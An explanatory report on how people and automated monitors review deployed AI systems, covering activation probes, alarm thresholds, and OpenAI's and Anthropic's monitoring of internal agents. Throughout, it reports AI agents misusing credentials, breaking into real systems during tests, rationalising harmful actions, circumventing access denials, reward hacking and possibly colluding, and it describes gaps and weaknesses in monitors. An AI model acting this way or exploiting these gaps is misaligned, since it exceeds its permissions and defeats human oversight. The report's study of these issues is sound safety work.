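# Human review of interpretability signals and monitoring metrics in deployed AI systems

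## What is reviewed, and where do people come in?

Companies, hospitals, banks and public agencies that run AI systems collect information about how those systems behave in use. Some of it comes from interpretability, the study of the numerical activity inside a model that produces its answers. Some comes from other AI models that read records of the system's work, and some from counts such as errors per hour or refusals per day. In human review, people judge whether a signal points to a real problem and decide how to respond. Review is still needed after release because most testing before release takes place in controlled settings. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that models in real use do not always perform as such tests predict.

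### One flagged transcript

In an invented but ordinary case, an engineer asks a company's agent to speed up a nightly job that copies sales data. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task, for example by running code. Partway through the task, the agent turns out to lack access to a storage folder. It searches the project's files, finds another employee's access key, uses it to finish the task and reports success.

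The company's software logs the session as a transcript, which includes the engineer's prompts, the agent's replies, every tool call with its result, and the chain of thought, the reasoning text that the model wrote before it acted. That night a monitor goes through the day's transcripts. A monitor is an automated system, often another AI model, that examines a model's activity and flags, or marks, transcripts and events that may need attention. It flags this transcript with a severity of 7 out of 10 and attaches a reason: the agent used a credential that nobody had issued for the task.

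Many flags are false alarms, so a second automated filter checks them against the company's list of shared keys and discards the ones that look harmless. This key is not on the list, so the flag goes to a reviewer, a person who examines flagged or sampled material and decides what it shows. She finds the line in the chain of thought where the model wrote that the key was in a shared folder and so was probably free to use. Then she asks the team that owns the folder. If the team keeps the key there for everyone to use, she dismisses the flag. If not, she can search for other sessions in which agents used the same key, restrict what the agent can access, or report the matter to the security department. If she lacks the authority for a step, she escalates the case, which means passing it to someone who has that authority.

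*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a summary from GovAI, an AI governance research institute, describes the same sequence at AI developers that monitor their own agents and highlights the filter in the middle. If the filter wrongly discards a harmful transcript, no person sees it, but it would still be included as caught in a count of the monitor's flags.

### Three kinds of signal

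The flag in this story is a transcript signal, which is a monitor's mark on a record with a stated reason. The flag is easy to work with because a reviewer can compare the reason with the record line by line. However, the reason is a model's output and may be wrong.

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal numerical activity and outputs a score for one property, such as whether a request seeks help with a cyberattack, without giving a reason. A score of 0.93 means little until someone sets a threshold above which the system acts. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built such probes at Google DeepMind. They chose thresholds that minimised a weighted sum of false alarms and misses, with the heaviest weight on false alarms over ordinary harmless traffic. They also tested a version with two thresholds. The system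 treats requests that score below the lower threshold as harmless and those above the upper one as attacks, and it consults a language model, which reads the request itself, only for scores in between. Consulting the language model on about 8 per cent of cases gave a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. People decide beforehand how many false alarms they will accept for each miss, and they see the resulting cases afterwards if the organisation sends them, but no person takes part in the sorting itself.

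An aggregate metric is a statistic over many sessions. Suppose a model usually refuses 2 per cent of requests, but one day it refuses 5 per cent. Each transcript may look normal on its own. A new version of the model may be more cautious, customers may have started asking about medicines, or someone may be sending thousands of harmful requests. A rise in flags per day is even more ambiguous, because a change to the monitor's instructions can double the number of flags even if the agents behave as before.

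Rao and colleagues sort what organisations measure into six groups: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure holds up, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law and other rules, and how it affects people at large. One recurring worry is drift, a change over time in the data a system receives or in how well it performs. Participants in the survey's workshops wanted organisations to set a baseline for each measure, then "deviation thresholds" that trigger a review or a correction. One participant said it was unclear what the plan is once an anomaly turns up. Rao and colleagues collected these statements from practitioners but did not measure how common the problems are.

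### How often a flag is right

A few ratios describe how well a monitor works and how much of a reviewer's time it wastes. Suppose a company's agents produce 12,500 transcripts in a week and the monitor examines 10,000 of them. Coverage, the share of activity that a monitor examines at all, is then 80 per cent. Suppose also that 50 of the examined transcripts are truly concerning, and that the monitor sorts them like this:

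| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly concerning | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 239 | 9,761 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of concerning cases that the monitor flags (40 of 50, or 80 per cent). The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags (199 of 9,950, or 2 per cent). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly concerning (40 of 239, or about 17 per cent). Because harmless transcripts are so much more common than concerning ones, a monitor with a 2 per cent false positive rate still sends the reviewer about five false alarms for every real case. If there were 5 concerning transcripts instead of 50, the same monitor would catch 4 of them and raise about 200 false alarms, and its precision would drop to about 2 per cent.

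Kramár and colleagues report false positive rates and false negative rates (the share of harmful cases missed, or 100 per cent minus recall). These rates are useful for comparing classifiers, but they are not enough to work out how many of a probe's alarms in live traffic would be real. That also depends on how rare attacks are in that traffic.

Coverage matters just as much, and a recall figure can leave out misconduct in transcripts that were never examined. If the 2,500 unexamined transcripts contain misconduct at the same rate as the rest, they hold about 12 more concerning cases, and the company catches 40 of about 62, under two thirds. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that the most capable monitors are too expensive to run on everything, so developers often apply cheaper ones broadly and reserve the strong ones for riskier activity.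 Gaps can then arise because some activity is exempt altogether, the rule for assigning monitors sends risky work to a weak one, or the records are incomplete.

### Four jobs under one name

"Human review" can mean judging single cases, as the reviewer did with the borrowed key. Google's *Abuse monitoring*, a policy page for developers who build on its Gemini models, describes a process in which authorised employees may look at flagged content and "confirm or correct" the automated classification, following written guidelines. As a consequence, Google may email the customer, limit their usage, or suspend or close their account. If Google contacts a customer about suspension or closure, it provides a link to appeal.

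People also check the monitor's accuracy. Judging flagged transcripts measures only precision, because reviewers never see the 10 concerning cases in the table that the monitor missed. Finding those by reading unflagged transcripts at random is slow, since a sample of 500 from the 9,761 would contain, on average, half of one concerning case. Developers therefore also test whether monitors and reviewers catch synthetic cases, which are transcripts constructed to contain known misconduct. GovAI recommends that companies publish how many of these cases reach human review and how many of those the reviewers then escalate, but cautions that these numbers are informative only if the constructed cases resemble real ones.

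People also review trends, because some harms can't be seen in any single conversation. A click farm, an operation that generates fake engagement online, may send a model thousands of requests that each look innocent. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a method it calls hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises individual interactions and then summarises those summaries. This can reveal patterns across many interactions and help people decide what to read. Reviewers then judge the pattern, and the useful response may be to change a rule or a threshold without judging any individual user.

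People also review records to reconstruct what happened after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, went on site to investigate. According to Charnock and colleagues, the visit was planned for two days but lasted six. It covered roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, and the AI-assisted part of the analysis cost about $400,000. The investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and the transcripts omitted around 10 per cent of the tested agents' activity.

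Reconstructing past events can be an even larger task. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, a trade-press account, describes a two-stage search that selected 9.2 million transcripts for closer examination and used interpretability tools and other models to work out what had happened. Even so, the company did not find one January incident until August. A team that judges individual flags well may be unprepared for this work, which depends on which records were kept and whether anyone can search them.

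### Before the action or after it

The reviewer in the invented case read the transcript the next morning, long after the agent had used the key. This is offline monitoring, which means examining activity after it has happened rather than blocking it as it happens. It slows nobody down and gives the reviewer time to consult others, but it cannot undo a deletion or recall data that has already been sent outside the company. The delay therefore matters, and GovAI wants companies to report the time between an attack and its detection. Delay can also do harm during training, because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, unreviewed misbehaviour may carry over into the trained model.

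Reviewing an action before it happens prevents the harm but makes everyone wait. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites a statement by Anthropic that Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time idle, waiting for human input. That presumably includes waiting for new instructions as well as for approvals. Because the delays are so long, machines tend to do the routine checks before an action. A probe, for instance, can stop a reply before the model has written it. People still give the approvals when a mistake would be severe or hard to reverse, such as before starting an expensive training run or releasing a model.

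People can sometimes review an agent's action after it happens but before it has consequences. For example, an agent may write code on Monday that does not enter the product until Thursday, so a review on Wednesday can still keep bad code out of the product.

### Why people, and why for so few cases

People stay in the process partly because they have context. Whether the agent was free to use the key depended on the team's habits, which the reviewer could ask about but the transcript didn't show. People also have authority. Only someone authorised by the organisation can close a customer's account or halt a project, so a signal changes nothing if it reaches only people without that authority. One participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues ran asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" And people can answer for a decision afterwards, to the customer who appeals or to a board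 or regulator that wants to know why nobody acted on a warning.

Pistillo and colleagues find that people (chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees) still make the consequential decisions at AI developers about whether to go ahead or stop. Review is much more automated. Combining two of Anthropic's disclosures, they estimate that about 100,000 transcripts are flagged each week and that people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, after automated filtering and with AI-written summaries. Companies publish such numbers voluntarily and by their own definitions, so the ratio is reliable only to an order of magnitude.

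People cannot read everything at that scale. At ten minutes each, 100,000 flags would take more than 400 people a full working week. Qualified reviewers are scarce and expensive, as participants in the NIST workshops complained. Many transcripts also contain private or confidential material, which is exposed further with each additional reader. Agents also produce work faster than anyone can follow it. Pistillo and colleagues argue that this volume leaves reviewers with two bad options, to approve work they have not properly examined or to hand more of the examining to AI agents. Their report is a call for regulation and focuses on the dangers, but the choice it describes does follow from the volume of work.

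## What can a reviewer learn from a model's internal signals?

A transcript records what a model read and wrote. The model also computes many numbers in between, and some of them reflect things that no one can learn from the text. Probes reduce these numbers to a score, while newer tools translate them into words. Both can help a reviewer decide where to look, but neither is enough to decide a case on its own.

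### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each of its layers it computes a list of numbers for every token. These numbers are its activations, and one list may hold thousands of them. The simplest activation probe is linear, which means that it multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. People build one in five steps:

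1. They collect examples and label each one, for instance 1 for a request that seeks help with a cyberattack and 0 for a harmless request.
2. They run the model on every example and record the activations at one layer. To get a single list per request, they can average over its tokens. Call that list h.
3. A program searches for a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, that produce high scores for the examples labelled 1 and low scores for those labelled 0.
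4. For a new request, the probe computes score = sigmoid(w·h + b). Here w·h is the sum of each activation times its weight, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
5. People choose a threshold above which the system acts, using labelled examples that played no part in step 3.

Suppose h holds three numbers, (0.5, 2.0, −1.0), the weights are (1.0, 1.5, −0.5) and b is −2.0. Multiplying each number by its weight gives 0.5, 3.0 and 0.5, which add up to 4.0. Adding b gives 2.0, and sigmoid(2.0) is about 0.88. The system would act on this request if the threshold were 0.8 but let it through if the threshold were 0.9. Another request, with activations (0.5, 0.4, 1.0), has a total of −1.4 after adding b and a score of about 0.20.

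The arithmetic is easy to follow, but a reviewer can't tell from it why the probe fired. Most of the 0.88 comes from the second number in the list, which has no name. The probe may have reacted to an attack, to a word that often appears near attacks, or to a quirk in the labelled examples. A score of 0.88 also doesn't mean an 88 per cent chance of an attack, because attacks are usually much rarer in real traffic than among the labelled examples. A probe that reads the request runs before the model answers, so the score is the same whether the model then helps or refuses, and whether or not anyone is harmed. For the reviewer with the borrowed access key, a high score for "unauthorised access" would be a reason to open the transcript, but she would still have to ask the team that owns the folder whether the access was authorised.

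### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built their probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among the inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is hard because attackers, security staff and ordinary programmers make similar requests. A student may ask how a famous breach worked, and a developer may ask the model to look for vulnerabilities in her own code. Cybersecurity experts collected and labelled harmless requests like these so that the researchers could count false alarms on them separately. When choosing a threshold, the researchers gave the false alarm rate on everyday traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate, but gave the rate on the harmless security requests less than half the weight of the miss rate. These weights reflect a judgement about which users the system may inconvenience, and another company could reasonably choose different weights.

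Long inputs caused the most trouble. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, enough for several code repositories, and a harmful request may be a tiny part of that. A probe that averages over all tokens dilutes the request's signal. In the tests, a linear probe of this kind missed 14 per cent of short attacks but 99 per cent of long ones. Probes that keep only the highest-scoring tokens are prone to false alarms, because something in a million tokens nearly always looks suspicious. One probe of this kind caught every long attack but raised false alarms on 82 per cent of the long harmless inputs.

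The probe the researchers selected slides a ten-token window along the input, computes a weighted average within each window and keeps the highest result. Although they trained it only on short inputs, it missed 3 per cent of long attacks and raised false alarms on about 1 per cent of long harmless inputs. Training a probe on long inputs worked about as well but took 22 times the resources. The selected probe still missed 26 per cent of the attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, and every classifier in the study let some deliberately disguised requests through.

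The selected probe had an overall weighted error of 2.64 per cent, against 2.04 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash when the researchers prompted it to classify the same requests. These figures average false alarms and misses using the weights described above, so they are not the percentage of attacks that get through. The probe is much cheaper to run. The monitored model computes its activations anyway, and reading them costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model as a classifier. The version with two thresholds, known as a cascade, cost about one fiftieth as much to run as Flash alone. The evidence for that saving is much stronger than the evidence for the cascade's gain in accuracy.

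Kramár and colleagues state that their findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in public versions of Gemini. This does not establish which design and thresholds those probes use, or how often they raise an alarm in live traffic. In the paper, human experts label examples, but the description of the system does not mention human reviewers of the alarms.

### What would justify an alarm

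Researchers often summarise a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen concerning case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but an organisation that acts on scores must pick one, and it usually picks a strict one because it can tolerate only a few false alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) sets out what must be true before a good AUROC can support an alarm. It requires a developer to settle eight matters in advance. The right-hand column shows the answers for a test with AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which an agent encounters a malicious instruction planted in the result of a tool call.

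| Matter | Question | Answer in the AgentDojo test |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What does the score predict? | Whether the agent carries out the planted instruction |
| Observability | What else could a monitor see at that moment? | The full visible history, including the planted text |
| Identity | Which cases are too alike to appear in both training and test data? | Runs of the same user task |
| Timing | When does the monitor read the activations? | At the agent's first step after the planted text |
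| Unit | What does one alarm apply to? | A case made up of ten attempts |
| Comparator | What should the probe beat? | Word statistics, tool data and a larger language model's forecasts |
| Calibration | Which separate cases set the threshold? | Harmless attempts from cases set aside for this |
| Cost | What do alarms and misses cost? | Alarm and detection rates only, with no measure of reviewers' time |

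A false alarm rate can be much higher per task than per step. Suppose a probe wrongly fires on 5 per cent of an agent's harmless steps. If these errors are independent, a harmless task with ten steps has a probability of 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent, of triggering at least one false alarm. With 20 steps, the probability is 64 per cent. Reviewers open tasks, so the task-level rate determines their workload. Google's selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of short, everyday coding requests. If its errors were independent, about 13 per cent of harmless sessions with 20 such requests would contain a false alarm. Real errors probably cluster, which would lower this figure.

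A team also needs enough harmless cases to set a strict threshold. Suppose it sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases. The true false alarm rate can exceed 5 per cent only if all m cases scored below the level that 5 per cent of harmless cases exceed. The probability of that is 0.95^m, which drops below 5 per cent once m reaches 59. With fewer cases, the team can't claim with 95 per cent confidence that the false alarm rate is at most 5 per cent, whatever its test results. For a 10 per cent rate, it needs 29 cases at the same confidence level.

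Gao distinguishes three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that a model's activations contain information about the target. A stronger one is that a probe predicts the target better than a capable monitor that sees only the text available at the same moment. To claim a valid alarm policy, a developer must also fix the threshold on separate cases and show that it keeps false alarms within the limit and catches enough concerning cases on new data. For "enough", Gao set 80 per cent in advance. The results below are for monitors that combine activations with text:

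| Test | What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Caught with a 5% false alarm limit | Caught with a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.96 | 64% | 74% |
| LASR | Whether a model will refuse a request | 0.93 | 72% | 78% |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will obey a planted instruction | 0.80 | 3% | 58% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a web agent will fail its task | 0.87 | No threshold | No threshold |

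None of the four reached a valid alarm policy. Activations helped in the first two. On Models Under Pressure, adding them raised the share of cases caught at the 5 per cent limit from 38 to 64 per cent. On AgentDojo they added nothing, and the threshold meant to allow 10 per cent false alarms produced 20 per cent on new cases. Another AgentDojo monitor, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 but, at the 5 per cent limit, caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, so the monitor raised no alarms, which a dashboard would have shown as a false alarm rate of zero.

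These are small tests on small open models, and two of them reanalyse data whose earlier results were known. The AgentDojo test also had only 38 of the planned 40 unsafe cases. Still, the results show that a reviewer who receives a probe alarm needs to know more than the probe's AUROC, above all how often the same threshold triggers an alarm on harmless tasks like the one at hand. Gao tested no probes at large companies, so the results do not show that those fail.

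### Readings in words

A score measures one property that somebody chose beforehand. Other interpretability readouts can reveal things nobody thought to look for. One approach breaks an activation down into a few patterns, called sparse features, from a large learned collection. A person or a model labels each feature by summarizing the texts that activate it most strongly. A feature that activates on passages about passwords might be labeled "credentials", but such a label can be too broad or wrong.

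Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations in whole paragraphs. One copy of a language model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The idea is that a description the second copy can work from must contain the important information. However, the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, and Anthropic warns that the method can make things up. Anthropic has also described activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations in plain language. A reviewer could ask an oracle a specific question, but would need to check the answer because it is also a model's output.

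Readings of a model's internal signals are most useful when they lead to something people can verify by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and Anthropic reports that text descriptions of its activations helped researchers find the training data responsible, which the team could then inspect directly. In another Anthropic example, descriptions indicated that Claude Mythos Preview was thinking about how to avoid detection while cheating on a training task. This is harder to confirm because the model never wrote that thought down, so reviewers have no record to check the description against.

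### Internal readings in an incident investigation

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how far reviewers can rely on such readings in a serious case. During security tests, Claude models had broken into real systems on the internet, although they had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation. The investigators wanted to know whether its activations showed doubts that it had not written down.

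The researchers used text descriptions and a simpler tool, the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. In sentences that called the environment simulated, the lens detected words of doubt such as "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of token positions, compared with 8.2 per cent in matched sentences. The text descriptions also suggested some doubt. The model referred to a simulation in 234 of its actions, and for 44 of these (19 per cent) the descriptions suggested that the environment was real, though the surrounding text did not.

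Neither result is strong. The gap between 11.6 and 8.2 per cent is small, and the 19 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same descriptions appear when a model really is in a simulation. Anthropic calls the findings inconclusive on their own and says they "weakly suggest" a mismatch between what the model wrote and its internal state.

The investigators also looked for signs that the model was rationalising, or constructing excuses to carry on. They stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model about its situation. In 2,430 answers, Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. Of these, 103 (4 per cent) showed a stable signal of rationalising, meaning one that appeared at ten or more tokens in at least three of five repeated readings. Anthropic also offers an innocent explanation, which is that the model was writing out an argument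 that its environment was simulated, so a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only restate the text.

The investigators added a check with a second model. In 210 answers, this model said it would not act against a real target and then continued its task. Ten of these answers showed the signal. The investigators found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This difference makes it less likely that the tool produces the signal everywhere, but it is based on only ten answers with the signal.

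Experiments on behaviour gave clearer results. The investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79 per cent of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement in about 1 per cent of its actions. The investigators also edited the transcript and let the model continue from there. Adding signs of a real system just before the model settled on its attack plan raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still went ahead about as often. Both experiments measure what the model does under changed conditions, so neither needs access to its activations. The internal readings agreed with the experiments, but the case against the model's stated belief would be nearly as strong without those readings.

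Language models sorted most of the outputs, including chain-of-thought excerpts and answers to follow-up questions. Staff designed these automated graders and read through the outputs they flagged, but there were too many to verify them all. Anthropic therefore has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage, since a grader that is slightly too strict will be too strict in both conditions. It also published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can examine it.

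### Chain of thought as evidence

Anthropic has put effort into internal readings, but it puts more trust in chain of thought and in answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. A reviewer can quote a line of reasoning, compare it with the action that followed and show both to a colleague. Activation readings depend more on technical choices and are more open to interpretation, but they do not depend on the model's account of itself being honest and complete.

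A model's written reasoning can mislead even when nothing suggests a deliberate lie. In July 2026 Anthropic stated, based on its models' written reasoning, that they had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran into a similar problem in its own security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the institute found that the model would agree that attacking a target was harmful and then attack it anyway.

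Questioning the model does not solve this problem, because its answers vary with the wording of the question. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers to an ordinary follow-up question, and in 27 per cent when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read. When it gave a small chance of real harm, such as 10 per cent, and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent.

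Training can also make written reasoning less informative. If developers reward or penalise a model for its chain of thought, it may learn to write reasoning that looks acceptable while it acts as before. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discloses that errors in the company's software led some training runs to include the chain of thought. The company has since added technical safeguards against this. The disclosure gives reviewers cause to be careful with reasoning that looks innocent, though it does not establish that any model learned to hide its reasoning.

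A model's written reasoning can persuade an automated monitor as well as a person. Anthropic's offline monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. With the chain of thought removed, it flagged about 50 per cent. Removing the reasoning does not always help. In the incident with the second model, the monitor flagged the case only because the model had identified the harm in its chain of thought, and it flagged nothing when that text was removed. The evidence favours reading a transcript twice, first with only the actions and tool results to see what happened, and then with the reasoning to see whether it fits.

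### Who reads these signals now

Companies already use internal signals routinely, but mostly automated systems act on them. Google runs probes on live requests to Gemini. Anthropic's cyberattack classifiers also produce probe scores, and a single flagged turn is enough to end a session. When Anthropic applied these classifiers to the actions in three of the incident transcripts, each classifier flagged more than 40 per cent of the turns.

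The documented cases of people reading internal signals come from research and special investigations, such as those that traced the odd language switches or analysed the 2026 incidents. Noqta's *Anthropic Translates Claude's Thoughts Into Plain English With Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a news item, reports a pre-release audit in which descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations showed that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. In each case, specialists had a question and time to investigate it with several methods.

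No AI company has publicly described staff who routinely read probe scores or activation descriptions when they review flagged cases. The everyday reviewers they have described use transcripts, transcript summaries and the reasons that monitors attach to their flags.

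## How do AI companies review the work of their own agents?

AI developers use agents for much of their own work, including safety research and training new models, which gives the agents unusual access. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agents can inspect the documentation and code behind the company's safeguards and in some cases try to alter them. According to GovAI, developers worry that a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions) could use such access to sabotage research into the risks it poses.

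OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of how they monitor their own agents. At both companies, a model reads the transcripts first, and people see only a small share of them. The companies differ in how much the model reads, how they narrow down the cases, and which staff see the remaining ones.

### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor that checks its internal coding agents after each session ends. The monitor runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking model and reads the whole transcript, including the standing instructions from the developer who set up the agent. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with what the user wanted or with the company's security and compliance rules, then assigns each suspicious case a category and severity level. According to Tarre, the monitor covers more than 99.9 per cent of traffic.

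The monitor finishes within 30 minutes of the end of a session, and an alert can then go out to a human reviewer. OpenAI does not appear to have published how long alerts wait for review. A session can last for hours, so a harmful action near its start may be much more than half an hour old when the monitor reads it. OpenAI wants to shorten the delay and says the monitor might eventually check actions before an agent takes them.

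At OpenAI, alerts go to the Safety Oversight team and the Security Incident Response and Investigation team. People see only the sessions that the monitor marks as problematic. OpenAI presents this as a benefit because it limits how much of the logs people have to read.

Over five months, the monitor examined tens of millions of sessions. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misconduct such as coherent scheming, in which a model secretly and consistently pursues its own goal. About 1,000 reached a moderate level, or one in 20,000 if the total was 20 million.

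Many of the 1,000 moderate cases came from red-teaming, in which staff provoke or stage misconduct to see whether the safeguards respond. Doing this on a live system gives reviewers practice, since real misconduct is rare enough that they might otherwise go weeks without a case. It also tests the monitor, because an absence of alerts could mean either that the agents are behaving well or that the monitor is broken. A working monitor should flag staged and real cases alike, so both end up in the same count. OpenAI has not said how many of the cases were real. The number could be a handful or several hundred, so the total is a better guide to the reviewers' workload than to how often the agents misbehave.

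In one of the cases, an agent met an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around the restriction before it settled on an approach that respected it. Reviewers investigated the alert and found that the wording of OpenAI's own instructions to the agent had encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI rewrote the instructions, and similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop. A reviewer who only judged whether the agent broke a rule would have missed the problem with the instructions, which was the easiest part for the company to fix.

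When OpenAI also compared the monitor's flags with employees' reports, the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, plus others that might have gone unnoticed. The extra cases are good evidence that people overlook some of what their own agents do. The comparison is weaker evidence about what the monitor misses, because employees tend to report conspicuous behavior. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet measure with confidence how much the monitor misses in real traffic.

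These figures cover coding work up to March 2026. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were taking part in a test, and the March figures don't cover how OpenAI supervised such tests.

### How Anthropic gets from 10,000 flags to 20 transcripts

Anthropic has described its arrangement in a series of risk reports that show how it has grown. The first was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which other Anthropic staff and METR each reviewed. It already covered automatic offline monitoring of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, as well as security monitoring and checks on code changes.

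According to weekly figures in Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026, a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.5 ran on at least a tenth of the code edits and commands that Claude Code produced for more than 90 per cent of employees. A small minority of employees had opted out, some for privacy reasons. Each time the monitor ran, it also read the agent's earlier actions in the same session, so it could cover more than a tenth of the actions. If it picks each action independently with a probability of 10 per cent, the chance that it runs at least once in a session of 20 actions is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent.

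This monitor raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, filtered out the common kinds of false alarm and summarised the remaining transcripts in layers. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, or one for every 500 flags.

According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the system had two monitors by April. One reads only what the agent wrote, including its chain of thought. The other also reads the prompts the agent received, and it examines everything the first flags. Anthropic examines between 0.02 and 100 per cent of traffic, depending on its type. Each monitor flags about 1 per cent of what it reads.

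An automated filter discards 95 per cent of the second monitor's flags, and layered summaries of the rest help to pick out the most concerning actions. About 30 of these summaries reach a researcher each week. Across both monitors, researchers read about 50 transcripts a week and escalate those that seem to need it.

If Pistillo and colleagues are right that Anthropic's monitors now flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, flags have grown about tenfold since the February report, while the number of transcripts people read has risen from about 20 to about 50. These figures are rough, and the two flag counts may not use the same unit. Still, the automated stages must have handled nearly all of the additional flags. How people design those stages now matters more than what they decide about any single transcript.

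One such choice is what counts as important. Anthropic designed the second stage to focus on serious risks such as sabotage of its safety research. The stage surfaced several of the most dangerous things Claude Mythos Preview did during internal use, and some dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected. It did not surface two incidents in which the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, although the monitor had flagged both. Anthropic thinks this was probably because of the emphasis on high-risk behaviour, and says it would have liked people to see these cases too.

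By the August report, Anthropic had changed its monitoring models more than its human review. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, reports that the newer Claude Opus 4.8 had taken over as the second monitor, and that roughly half of the text from agent software reached this monitor at some point. Researchers still read about 50 transcripts a week. A METR staff member had spent three weeks attacking the monitoring and had found new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The public report omits the details of known weaknesses so that future models cannot learn them.

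In the same report, Anthropic argued that it would probably notice if its models were seriously misbehaving. The blogger thezvi doubts this in *Anthropic Risk Report*, because the company learned of its models' break-ins during security tests only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search old records. This is a strong objection to the general claim that Anthropic would notice, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that the monitors catch much of what goes wrong in everyday coding, since routine monitoring did not cover most of those tests.

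On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had expanded offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its most capable agents. It is also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. The announcement did not include new figures for flags or for transcripts read. If researchers keep reading about 50 transcripts a week while the monitors process many more, the filters will have to discard an even larger share.

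### Review during training and testing

Agents also act during training, which needs a different kind of review. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts practice tasks and receives a score for each attempt. A task and its scoring rule are together called an environment. If the rule has a loophole, the model can learn to exploit it, which developers call reward hacking. Reviewers therefore have to judge the environments as well as what the model does in them.

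In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" during training, even in tasks that never mentioned one. The model had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. In response, the company discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier version of the model and changed the training environments.

By the spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. Automated tools flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide on each one, and problems arrived faster than staff could fix them. In April the company stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and returned them to use only after repairs. It is also tightening the rules for dismissing flags, because reviewers had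 wrongly dismissed some as false alarms.

Anthropic relies on Claude models to monitor and grade other Claude models, which could in principle cover for one another. Anthropic considers this unlikely, partly because researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and behavioural tests and found few important misses and no sign that a model had deliberately changed scores. They chose a substantial minority of these transcripts at random, by keyword search or by other methods that did not rely on a model's score. This is the right kind of check, because a dishonest monitor could not steer people away from a transcript they picked at random. But the researchers read only a tiny fraction of the material, so they could easily have missed rare collusion. Anthropic also tested whether a model acting as a monitor would overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. It found nothing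 concerning, but the tests were small, probably not very realistic and mostly graded by another Claude model.

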